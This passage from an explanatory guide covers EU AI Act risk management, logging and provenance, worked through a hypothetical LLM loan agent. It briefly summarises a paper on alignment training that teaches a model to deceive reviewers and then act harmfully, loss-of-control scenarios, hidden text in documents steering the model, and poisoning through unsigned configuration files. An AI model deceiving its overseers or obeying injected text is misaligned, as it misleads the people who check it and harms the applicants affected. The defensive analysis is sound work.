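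For the loan agent, it would make sense to use STPA first, to find the people and interactions that matter, and then FMEA on the 12 steps. The company could reserve fault trees for the few harms whose probability is worth calculating.

### Estimating the risk of a wrong record

Suppose the search returns the wrong person's record in 0.2% of applications, and that each such record is bad enough to cause a refusal unless someone notices. That makes 100 mismatches in 50,000 applications. If the model misses 30% of them, 30 reach the loan officer unnoticed. If the officer misses half of those, 15 people a year lose loans because of someone else's debts:

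50,000 × 0.002 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 15

The software company now adds an identity check, which compares the date of birth and address on the record with those on the application. It catches 90% of mismatches. Of the ten that get through, the model misses three and the officer misses half of those, leaving an average of 1.5 wrongful refusals a year.

The weak point is the officer's 50%. The company might have got that figure from a trial in which officers checked raw files with no recommendation in front of them. In daily work they see a fluent summary and a recommendation to refuse, and by this stage the model has already failed to notice the problem. If officers follow the recommendation and miss 90% of the errors, the results are very different:

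| | Officers miss 50% | Officers miss 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the identity check | 15 | 27 |
| With the identity check | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Multiplying the miss rates is still correct, but each has to be the rate for cases that the earlier safeguards missed. Safeguards are independent only if one failing does not make the next more likely to fail, so a loan officer who reads the model's summary is not independent of the model.

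The identity check may not fail independently either. The ten mismatches it misses could be the hardest to detect, such as a father and son with the same name and address, where the bureau's record lacks a date of birth. The model might then miss all ten instead of three, and officers who miss 90% would miss nine of them. The check would reduce wrongful refusals from 27 to nine, not to the 2.7 the company expected.

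Adding another language model as a checker may not help much. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists several ways agents can fail together. One is monoculture collapse, where agents built on the same or similar models share blind spots. Another is conformity bias, where agents go along with each other's answers. Cascading failures, where one error spreads from step to step, can affect even a single agent.

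The company can measure the officers' true miss rate by slipping invented applications with wrong records into their ordinary work, along with the agent's mistaken recommendations. It should test the whole sequence of safeguards the same way, because testing each one separately would give it the figure of 1.5.

Estimating severity is harder. A refusal that the lender corrects within two days is an annoyance, but one that leaves a courier without the van he works from could deprive him of his income. The company should estimate these outcomes separately, because an average would hide the more serious harm. It should also find out who the 15 people are, since name mismatches will probably affect communities with few surnames most often. If 10 of the 15 came from a group that makes 2,000 applications a year, its members would face a rate of 0.5%, about 48 times that of everyone else. Article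 9 requires providers to consider vulnerable groups, and the overall rate of 0.03% would not reveal this disparity.

### Controls, in order

Product-safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put protection between the hazard and the person, and they rely on warnings and training only for the remaining risk. Article 9 already sets similar priorities. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and keeps mitigation for risks that they cannot eliminate. The new standard mainly spells out the order. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrotechnical association VDE, understates Article 9 by crediting the order to the standard and suggesting that Article 9 sets no priorities.

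The software company could eliminate the hazard of retrieving the wrong person's record by having applicants log in to the credit bureau and release their own records. The agent would then no longer search by name, so it could not confuse namesakes. The identity check and the loan officer's review are protective measures. A warning about namesakes in the lender's instructions has the lowest priority, because it depends on the attention of an officer who already misses nine errors in ten.

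The login would also protect the people whose credit records are pulled into somebody else's application by a name search. This happens to 100 people a year, and the officer can't prevent it by being more careful.

Controls can create new hazards. Some applicants may be unable to use the login and would need another way to apply. The identity check could raise false alarms for people who have moved house or changed their name. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 49,900 correct records, officers would receive 499 false alarms a year alongside 90 real ones, and might start dismissing them all without checking. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem with the monitoring dashboard for their trail chatbot, where nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly or keep reading the alerts once tired of them. Article 9 requires providers to take account of how their measures interact, so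 the company would have to estimate the risk again with the controls in place.

A control can also make a harm less severe. If the lender showed refused applicants the name and address on the credit record it used, many could spot the mismatch themselves. If the lender then corrected it quickly, the harm would be only a delay.

### How much risk is acceptable

An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, that defines what level of risk or what test result is good enough. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. Otherwise, a provider that has just measured 2.7 wrongful refusals a year will be tempted to set the limit at three.

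Suppose the software company had set a limit of two a year for this hazard. The agent would pass with the independent estimate of 1.5 but fail with the measured 2.7, so whether it went on sale would have depended on the assumption about the officer.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls. The provider must find it acceptable for each hazard and then for the system as a whole, and CEN's draft has separate processes for setting the criteria for each. A company could accept twenty hazards that each leave 1.5 wrongful refusals without noticing that they add up to 30. According to VDE, the provider may not place the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable.

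CEN's draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". There are decent reasons for this. A level that suited consumer credit would make no sense for exam marking or medical triage, and any fixed number would become outdated as the technology improved. The provider also knows more about its system than a standards committee could.

The committee may also be the wrong body to decide how many wrongful refusals a society should accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to settle the legal and political questions behind the requirements. Most of the experts in its study identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. But a company would have less standing than the committee to make this decision, because it has a product to sell.

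The main argument against letting providers choose the limit is that a stricter one costs them money and benefits applicants, who are not their customers. The American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open to a range of interpretations, with the provider judging the level of risk. Similar companies could therefore set very different limits, such as two and 20 wrongful refusals a year, and all claim to follow the standard, as they could under NIST's framework. Requiring objective criteria only partly helps, since the laxer limit is also objective.

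The draft's annexes on the evidence behind acceptability criteria and on criteria for interference with fundamental rights are informative, so providers don't have to follow them. Leaving the acceptable level of risk open is defensible for a first standard covering so many uses, but it would be much easier to defend if authorities compared the limits set by providers of similar systems and asked those with lenient limits to justify them.

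### The risk management file

CEN's drafters define the risk management file as the set of records and other documents that risk management produces. It need not be a single document. What matters is that someone can start from any hazard and follow it to a control, a test and a result. For the wrong-record hazard, part of the file might look like this:

| Hazard or risk | Control | Test | Criterion | Result | Decision |
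|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns another person's record | Identity check | 1,000 planted mismatches | Catches at least 90% | Caught 900 | Keep |
| Officer follows a wrong recommendation | Officer compares identity details before approving | 200 planted errors that the model has missed | Misses at most 50% | Missed 180 | Redesign the screen and retest |
| Wrongful refusals from both together | All current controls | Calculation from the measured rates | At most two a year | 2.7 | Do not release |

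The file also has to link each requirement back to the hazard it addresses. If a developer later proposes removing the identity check because it slows the agent down, the file should show which hazard would return. STPA makes these links fairly easy to keep because, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out, each requirement it produces traces back to a hazard and a loss. Under the recital on risk management, providers should also justify and document significant decisions, which for the loan agent would include the reasons for choosing a limit of two.

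An auditor could find such a file complete and still learn little from it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's duties into two types of checks: reviews of procedures and safeguards, and tests of how the system behaves. It places human supervision under reviews, where an assessor confirms that a person can supervise the system and intervene. The loan officer would easily pass that review because she can reject any recommendation, but only a behavioural test would reveal that she misses nine in ten errors.

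The provider reviews the whole process before release and reopens it when evidence from use contradicts an estimate. For instance, if the lender reports four wrong-record refusals in the first three months, the provider should doubt its estimate of 2.7 a year and look for what the analysis missed.

### Severe risks from advanced models

The loan agent's provider can count errors in past applications, but the company that trains the language model has no past cases to count for the dangers it worries about most, such as loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model.

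*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies standard engineering methods to such dangers. Its example of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines the training meant to align a model with human wishes. This training fails when it rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, because the model learns to deceive. The model then takes harmful actions of its own to pursue its goals. An extended version of the method ranks the failure by severity and probability. The severity is catastrophic and the probability is "low but non-zero", so the failure receives an extreme score, which supports spending more on quantification and safeguards.

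A developer can use this score to prioritize risks, but not to measure them. Once the severity is catastrophic, almost any probability above zero produces an extreme score, so the developer couldn't use it to tell which of two catastrophes was more likely, or whether a new safeguard had halved the risk.

To estimate the probability of a scenario, a developer can break it into steps, ask experts for the probability of each, and multiply. Small disagreements about each step then compound. If a scenario has five steps and the experts give each a 10% chance, the overall probability is one in 100,000. If every estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is about one in 400. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, it is about one in 24 million. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a model capable enough to manage the first is probably better than average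 at the rest. The loan officer example has the same problem, but planting 200 test cases and counting the results is not an option here.

Some analysts avoid estimating probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to analyse, among other hazards, the possibility that a model outgrows its safeguards. One resulting constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Another is that the system must detect when they fall behind and either strengthen them or restrict what the model can do. Neither constraint includes a probability, but both assume that the developer can measure the model's capabilities, so some of the uncertainty shifts to the capability tests.

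### The limits of measurement

Critics of this approach object that it requires numbers nobody can supply. Their objection is strong for catastrophes, where a probability not based on observed frequencies is an opinion expressed as a number. Their objection on rights is different. If an agent refuses an applicant because of her surname, its correct treatment of thousands of other people is no comfort to her, and calling her refusal "acceptable residual risk" seems to misunderstand what a right is. European product law offers little experience to draw on. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had previously used harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label on toys and appliances, to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

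The objection applies more to some risks than to others. The lender can measure how often its officers miss a wrong record, and being unable to measure other risks is no reason not to measure this one. Even a rough estimate can help in choosing between controls. For example, the login is a better control than the warning in the instructions whether the mismatch rate is 0.1% or 0.4%.

Where rights are at stake, defenders can point out that lenders wrongly refused people long before they had AI. Nobody proposes to ban lending until the error rate is zero, so someone must decide when a process is good enough, and it is better to decide openly. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects "acceptable residual risk" to proportionality, precaution and the safety-regulation principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, meeting a numerical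 limit isn't enough. If the login were cheap and removed the hazard, the software company could not defend 2.7 wrongful refusals a year by pointing to a limit of three.

The word "reasonably" weakens this reply because it allows cost to be considered again. Article 9 requires design measures as far as technically feasible and does not mention cost, but it also limits the duty to risks that providers can reasonably reduce. A company could read that limit as permission to skip an expensive fix, while an applicant's lawyer would rely on the words "technically feasible".

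Engineers can also reduce risks they cannot quantify. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that don't require probabilities, such as dividing a system into compartments so that damage cannot spread, building in more strength than seems necessary, and making a system fail safely or shut down quickly. The loan agent would fail safely if any doubt about identity sent the application to a person who had not seen the recommendation. The company could adopt that rule without knowing the mismatch rate, but it would still need to count the cases to find out whether the rule worked.

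## Deciding what the system must log

The software company can check its estimate of wrongful refusals against real cases only if the agent recorded those cases in a log, a record of events that the system writes automatically as it runs. Before the agent handles its first application, the company has to choose which events to log, in how much detail, and how long to keep the records, because nobody can add a missing field once a complaint arrives.

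### What Article 12 requires

A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, ties those events to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification (an unplanned change after release that affects its legal compliance, or a change of the intended purpose that the provider assessed)
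- supporting post-market monitoring, the provider's systematic collection and review of evidence about a system in use
- helping the deployer monitor how the system operates.

The Act specifies the minimum that logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out wanted people from camera footage. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for lending systems. If the loan agent logged only that it started at 10:42, finished at 10:45 and had no errors, an authority would have to argue that this was not enough for the three purposes.

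*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports that the Commission's request for standards does not specify what logs must contain. The request asks for specifications that cover "all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale calls this circular because the law leaves the detail to a standard, and the request for that standard refers back to the law.

### How long the records last

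Article 19, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer. Article 18 requires the technical documentation, which describes the system's design, to remain available to authorities for ten years. An inspector in 2034 could therefore read how the agent of 2028 was meant to handle tax returns, but might find no logs of the returns it handled.

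The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a loan decision. An applicant refused in January might not suspect a mistake until August, when another lender accepts her income without question. The appliedAI Institute advises deployers to keep logs for the longer period where another law also sets one. That works when the other law requires longer storage, but data-protection law can override the six-month minimum and require earlier deletion. Financial institutions whose internal governance is already regulated keep these logs with the records that financial law requires, so the lender should also check how long those records must be kept.

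Both duties cover only logs under the party's control. Article 21 will let authorities request access to a provider's logs, with the same limit. Mahale points out that authorities will see only as much detail as the provider chose to record.

### How the draft standards fill the gap

CEN's draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, defines traceability in general as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", from specification to retirement. For Article 12, it uses the narrower definition based on automatic logs. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If the loan agent skips its identity check, that counts as an event, and a developer who logs only the functions that run would miss it.

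The draft groups events by their use. For the loan agent, they could include the following:

| Class of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Events for analysing hazardous situations, including those that may show the system presents a risk | The address on a credit record differs from the one on the application |
| Signs of a possible substantial modification | The supplier replaces the language model |
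| Events for post-market monitoring | The lender reverses a refusal after a complaint |
| Events that help the deployer monitor the system | A loan officer rejects the agent's recommendation |

The provider must also decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose. The draft adds requirements for hazardous situations with certain characteristics. If a harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The courier who loses his van might also lose customers permanently. He might take a year to discover that the lender used a stranger's debts, so keeping logs for six months would not be enough.

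Mahale had not read the draft but acknowledged that it might narrow the gap. It partly does, because it includes requirements for choosing which events to log and for reassessing that choice. Two providers could still follow the same method and end up logging different fields.

CEN's draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the engineering. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate division of labour: ISO develops the technical specification, and CEN fits it to the regulation. In the version that CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in November 2025, three kinds of trigger cause the system to write an entry:

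- **Operation** covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring** covers problems that other software detects, such as unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, or model drift, where performance changes over time.
- **Human oversight** covers interventions by people, such as an officer overruling the agent.

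The standard's information model is an optional example of how to structure the data. In the draft, a typical entry contains a time, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the information to log is mostly error details, including codes, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. Those details would help if the credit-bureau search crashed, but they would not reveal a wrong record, which produces no error code. The company also needs to log ordinary requests and their outcomes for this reason.

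The ISO document lists "user redress" among the possible objectives of logging, which goes beyond the three purposes in Article 12. It also requires the provider to justify its criteria for choosing events and to specify what the system does if the log storage fills up. The loan agent could stop accepting applications until logging resumes, because an applicant can wait an hour, but a system that controls a car's brakes has to keep running.

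### From a hazardous situation to a log entry

Both drafts make risk the basis for choosing what to log, so the software company can start with its risk management file:

1. Take one hazardous situation from the file.
2. Ask what someone would need to know afterwards to tell whether it happened, whom it affected and which safeguard failed.
3. Turn each answer into an event, and list the fields that the entry must contain.
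4. Set the storage period by how long the harm could take to surface, and limit access to the people who have to answer the questions.

| Hazardous situation | Question afterwards | Events and fields | Who needs access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer sees a recommendation based on a stranger's debts | Whose record did the search return, and which check missed it? | Search: record number and identity details. Identity check: details compared, result | Complaints staff |
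| The officer sees an income figure that the model misread | Where did the figure come from? | Model call: document, page, line, figure, model version | Complaints staff, software engineers |
| Hidden text in a bank statement influences the recommendation | What did the model receive that the officer could not see? | Text extraction: all extracted text, including invisible text | Security staff |
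| The officer approves a recommendation without reading the file | What did the officer open before deciding? | Decision: documents opened, time taken, decision, reason | The lender's compliance staff |

Before release, the company can test its logging by giving the logs of a few of its planted wrong-record applications to someone who did not build the agent. That person should be able to answer the questions in the table without asking a developer. ISO's drafters warn that nobody can fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, so the company should repeat the test after real complaints.

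### One entry from the loan agent

Suppose the agent has retrieved a self-employed applicant's tax return and asks the language model to find her income. Its log entry could look like this:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 2028-010112 | Links every step for this application |
| Step | 4 of 12, using the output of step 3 | Shows the order and the source of the input |
| Event | Model call: read income | Lets staff find all steps of this type |
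| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07.318 UTC; took 2.1 seconds | Places the step in sequence |
| Software | Agent 3.2.1; instructions version 18 | Identifies what the software company had built |
| Model | Version requested and version that answered, both 2028-01-20 | Reveals a change by the supplier |
| Input | Tax return D-3, page 2; its hash; full text sent to the model | Lets staff compare the figure with the document |
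| Output | Net profit €23,600, from line 31; full text of the answer | Shows what the agent passed on |
| Status | Completed; no retries; severity "information" | Separates faults from normal operation |
| Hazard | H-07, misread income | Links the entry to the risk management file |
| Storage | Full text for two years; complaints staff and two named engineers | Sets retention and access |

If the applicant says she earned more, the complaints staff can check line 31 on page 2. They may find that the model read that line correctly but should have used another one. They could not have discovered this from a log of the figure alone.

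The company can take some of its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. Its semantic conventions for generative AI define shared names for details such as the model requested, the model that answered and the tool called. Shared names make it easier to combine records from different suppliers' software. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span" and groups the spans from one request into a trace.

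The conventions serve engineers who need to keep a service running, so they don't cover everything the lender needs to know. Recording prompts and answers is optional, and a company that switches on only the basic settings might collect timings and word counts but no income figure. A span also records the operation that called it, which is not always the step whose output it used. The company would have to add a link to that step, along with the hazard number.

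The log entries cost little to store. With 12 entries for each of 50,000 applications, the agent writes 600,000 entries a year, which take up 12 GB at 20 kB each. Scanned documents would take up far more space, 500 GB a year if each application came with 10 MB of scans, so the lender should store each scan once and have the log entries refer to it.

### Privacy and the choice of what to store

Ten years of these logs would fit on a phone, so the reason to delete them is privacy rather than storage. They contain people's incomes, debts and sometimes family circumstances. The amended Article 2(7) in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that EU data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle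 called data minimisation, and may keep it only as long as they need it. Article 12 therefore gives the lender a reason to keep logs but does not permit it to keep everything indefinitely.

Mahale proposes keeping the record of each decision as long as the technical documentation. For the loan agent, that would mean keeping detailed files on 500,000 applications for ten years, though nearly all are undisputed. Mahale acknowledges that this raises a question under the GDPR but does not analyse it. Keeping every file for ten years would be hard to justify when the lender could keep only those for disputed cases longer.

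Full logs would also store another copy of a stranger's debts whenever the search returns the wrong person's record. But if the lender deletes everything that identifies the stranger, it can no longer show that the search returned the wrong record.

The lender's main options are to store the full content, a redacted version, or a hash, which is a short code computed from the content. Changing the content changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash.

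| Option | What staff can establish later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | Exactly what the model received and wrote | Creates a second store of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse |
| Redacted content | How the agent handled the remaining details | Can remove the evidence, since names and addresses reveal a wrong record |
| Hash only | Whether a file that someone still has is the one the agent used | Cannot show what a lost document contained, and does not match a new scan of the same page |

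A hash can also reveal the original value when there are few possible values. There are only about 36,500 possible dates of birth in a century, so anyone with an ordinary computer could hash them all and find the one that matches. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Mahale's specification allows hashes in place of the inputs and outputs, but only if someone can still retrieve the content during the storage period.

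A combination would suit the loan agent best. The lender could keep the full content for two years in a store that few people can open, then delete the text but keep the versions, step links, results and hashes. It would suspend deletion for any application under dispute. Engineers at the software company could usually work with copies from which the lender had removed names and account numbers. According to VDE, the international draft allows outside parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. The lender also has to protect the logs against alteration, which is a separate problem from privacy.

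### Where logs fail

Each log entry should record the model version that produced the response, because the version the agent requested may be only a general label. Suppliers often replace a model but keep its product name. If misread incomes doubled in June and the log recorded only that name, the lender could not tell whether the model had changed or the tax office had issued a new form.

Unlinked steps are hard to trace when several applications run at once. At 200 applications per eight-hour working day, a new one arrives every 2.4 minutes on average. If each takes the agent five minutes, two are usually running at the same time and their entries mix in the log. Sorting the entries by time will not show which tax return produced which income figure. In Mahale's specification, every step has a trajectory identifier, a position in the sequence and the identifier of the step whose output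 it used. These fields take up little space and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

The agent's 12 steps end with a recommendation, so it is easy to leave the human decision out of the log. The log would then show that the agent recommended a refusal but not whether the officer agreed. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires the log to identify the people who verified a result. The Act has no equivalent rule for loans, so the lender should add an entry showing what the officer had on screen, which documents she opened, what she decided and why. At 1 kB each, these 50,000 entries would add only 50 MB a year. Officers may reasonably object to being timed, and the lender should use the data to check whether the review works, not to set targets for speed.

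Companies can also keep good logs separately but be unable to combine them. The lender might hold the documents and the officer's decision, the software company the agent's steps, and the model's supplier the technical details of the model calls. If the lender stores its part for two years and the software company deletes its part after six months, the complete trajectory is available for only six months. Mahale proposes either making one party accountable for the whole record, or having all parties use a common identifier and document who holds which part. The software company cannot arrange this alone, so its contracts with the lender and the supplier should specify the storage periods and the identifier.

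### Does the right to an explanation already apply?

Mahale argues that postponing the logging duty in Article 12 has left a gap of about 16 months. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale says this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging duty will not apply until 2 December 2027. On that view, the refused applicant could now demand an explanation from a lender that had no duty under the Act to keep the records needed to give one.

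The timetable seems to support Mahale. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), also gives the August date, but the ministry wrote it before the postponement, when both duties were due to start on the same day.

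According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers output from "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, according to the Service Desk's answers to common questions, and it is in the postponed Section 1. If no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, the right exists but does not yet cover any decision.

Mahale's side can reasonably reply that Annex III already lists creditworthiness assessment, and that the legislators' recital explains the delay in terms of obligations, whereas Article 6 mainly classifies systems. The legislators could also have postponed Article 86, but did not. However, the binding text postpones the sections as a whole and makes an exception for only one paragraph of Article 6, the fifth, which suggests that the legislators meant the rest to wait. Annex III is also not enough to identify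 the high-risk systems, because Article 6 exempts some of the systems that Annex III lists.

The exemption for systems already on the market is another problem for Mahale's argument. The amended Article 111(2) grants it to "operators", a term that includes deployers. Read literally, it would exempt the lender from its duty to explain as well as the provider from its duty to log, and the exemption could last beyond 2027 for a loan agent in use today. A court might read it more narrowly, since the recital is about continued sales and not applicants' rights.

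Mahale is right about the logging date and right that no log content is prescribed for credit decisions, but Article 86 probably does not yet give the refused applicant a right to an explanation. The applicant may have that right under the GDPR. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites the Court of Justice's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An algorithm had rated a customer as too unreliable for a phone contract, and the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually profiled her. Where the GDPR gives a person this right, Article 86 does not apply.

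The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so the lender could reply that a loan officer makes the final decision. That reply is less convincing if officers miss 90% of the agent's mistakes. BEUC also argues that an explanation should help people recognise when human supervision was ineffective. To show that its officer did more than accept the recommendation, the lender will need the log entry that records what she opened, what she decided and why.

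## Tracing data and models, and protecting records from alteration

The log entry for the disputed tax return lists agent 3.2.1, instructions version 18 and a language model dated 20 January 2028. These details are useful to the complaints staff only if someone can look up what each version contained. The applicant may also wonder whether the lender edited the entry after she complained. The software company needs records of how it built each version, and the lender needs a way to show that nobody has altered the log.

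### From source data to deployed version

Provenance is the documented origin and history of a dataset, model, component or output. Suppose one of the tools that the loan agent calls is a small model that sorts documents by type, and the software company trained this model itself. The chain of records could look like this:

| Stage | Record | What staff can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 40,000 scanned documents from the lender's archive; the agreement allowing their use | Where the data came from |
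| Training set 7 | 36,000 documents; script 12 removed duplicates and names; two contractors labelled the rest | How the data changed, and who changed them |
| Document sorter 2.4 | Training set 7, code version 88, settings and test scores | Which data and code produced the model |
| Outside components | Language model 2028-01-20, through the supplier's interface; 64 open-source libraries | What other companies and developers supplied |
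| Agent 3.2.1 | Sorter 2.4, the outside components and instructions version 18 | What the release contained |
| Approval | Head of product, 21 February 2028; personal loans only; link to the test report | Who allowed the release, and on what conditions |
| Deployment | Live at the lender from 1 March 2028 | What was running on 14 March |

Each record has to identify the previous one exactly, so the company should store a hash of training set 7 with the set's name. If a developer later finds 300 tax returns in that set labelled as payslips, she can follow the records back to the contractors and forward to every release that used the set. The same records would help her trace examples planted by an attacker.

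Approvals are the easiest to lose because people often give them by email. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version was live, what instructions it had and who approved it, but the answers are scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

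Ojewale and colleagues propose recording human decisions in the same log as technical events. An approval, or a waiver of a normal control, gets its own entry with a named owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. A company could also require a matching approval before each deployment. They built a small Python library that records training runs, datasets, model requests and approvals in one log. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements, and they did not test whether real investigators work faster with such a log.

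### What the different records prove

Data lineage software records which files a script read, which version of the script ran and which file it produced. These records are good evidence of how a training set was produced, but they don't show that labels from contractors were correct.

People have to document what lineage tools don't record. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses. For example, the document sorter's card could warn that the company trained the sorter on very few foreign tax returns. Ojewale and colleagues point out that these documents describe a single point in time, so the company needs a new card for each version.

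A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Security staff use it to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, SPDX (2024) and CycloneDX, both cover AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines CycloneDX as a formal standard for software, hardware and machine learning models.

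Someone still has to decide which of the formats' fields to fill in. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. It covers the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance, and the bill itself. The entries include a hash of each model and dataset and the provenance of each dataset. The list doesn't cover who approved a release, so the software company would still need its approval records.

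Cryptographic signing protects the files themselves. The publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the files came from the holder of that key and have not changed since. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a widely used signing system that also verifies the signer's identity and enters the signature in a public log. Signatures help only if they are checked. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue, but enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

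*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not its configuration files or the templates that arrange its input. An attacker can alter those files to change how the model behaves without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package and checking the signature each time the model runs would prevent this.

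### How complete the records are in practice

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 models that each had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The bills scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. The average overstates how complete the bills are, because 20 of the points are for basic structural fields that every bill contained.

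| Information | Share of bills that included it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |

Nearly every bill had text in the description field, but only 211 had more than a placeholder. A buyer who checked only whether the field was filled would have accepted almost all of them.

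The generator may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 cases, which is hard to believe because stating intended use is part of a model card's purpose. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The differences between models are more convincing. Among models that named both a dataset and a research paper, 49% also listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that named neither.

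Many people who run a model on their own computers download a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature covers the original, so it cannot show that the copy is faithful. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of such copies to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. None recorded the software environment that produced the copy, partly because the file format has no field for it.

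In four repositories that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. A few more lines of documentation could therefore have let others check those files.

### When the model is behind a supplier's interface

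The software company cannot hash the language model because it has no copy. It sends text to the supplier's interface and receives an answer, and the supplier does not disclose the training data. Under the G7 list, authors should write "unknown" when they lack the version or cannot access the file. An accurate bill of materials for the loan agent would therefore have gaps for its most important component. The company can at least use CycloneDX to list the interface as an outside service, with its address and the data that flow to and from it.

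The model version reported in each response may stay the same even when the supplier switches to a compressed copy of the model, adds hidden instructions or changes a safety filter.

The software company can still keep its own evidence:

- the settings the agent used for each call, next to the reported version
- dated copies of the supplier's documentation and terms, because web pages change
- every change notice from the supplier, with the date it arrived
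- the answers to a fixed set of test documents.

Testing 20 documents each working morning would add about 5,000 model calls a year, or 2% of the agent's 250,000. If the model read 19 incomes correctly in May and only 12 in June, something would probably have changed, and the company could tell the supplier when. The test could miss a small change, and language models' outputs vary a little anyway, so it doesn't replace full retesting after a known change.

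The rest has to come through contracts. The lender usually has no contract with the model's supplier, so it has to make its demands to the software company, which then has to obtain the same terms from the supplier. The most useful would be:

- dated versions that stay available for a fixed period
- notice before a version changes or disappears, long enough for testing
- an identifier in each response that changes whenever the supplier alters anything that could affect the answer
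- a bill of materials, with a reason for each "unknown"
- a right for an independent auditor to inspect the records that the supplier will not publish.

Buyers requesting a software bill of materials can cite the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), which advises organisations to request one for the software they buy, including AI and online services. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026), so a contract should refer to the current edition.

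Undisclosed training data are harder to deal with. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a signed reference to an internal record, together with hashes and a few harmless details. If a supplier did this for its list of data sources, outsiders could not read the list, but an auditor who inspected it later could use the hash to check whether it had changed.

A small software company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. It would then control when the version changed and could hash every file, although the training data might still be secret. It would also have to maintain and secure the servers. For a lender that expects disputes, control over the version may be worth the extra work.

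### Making changes to the log visible

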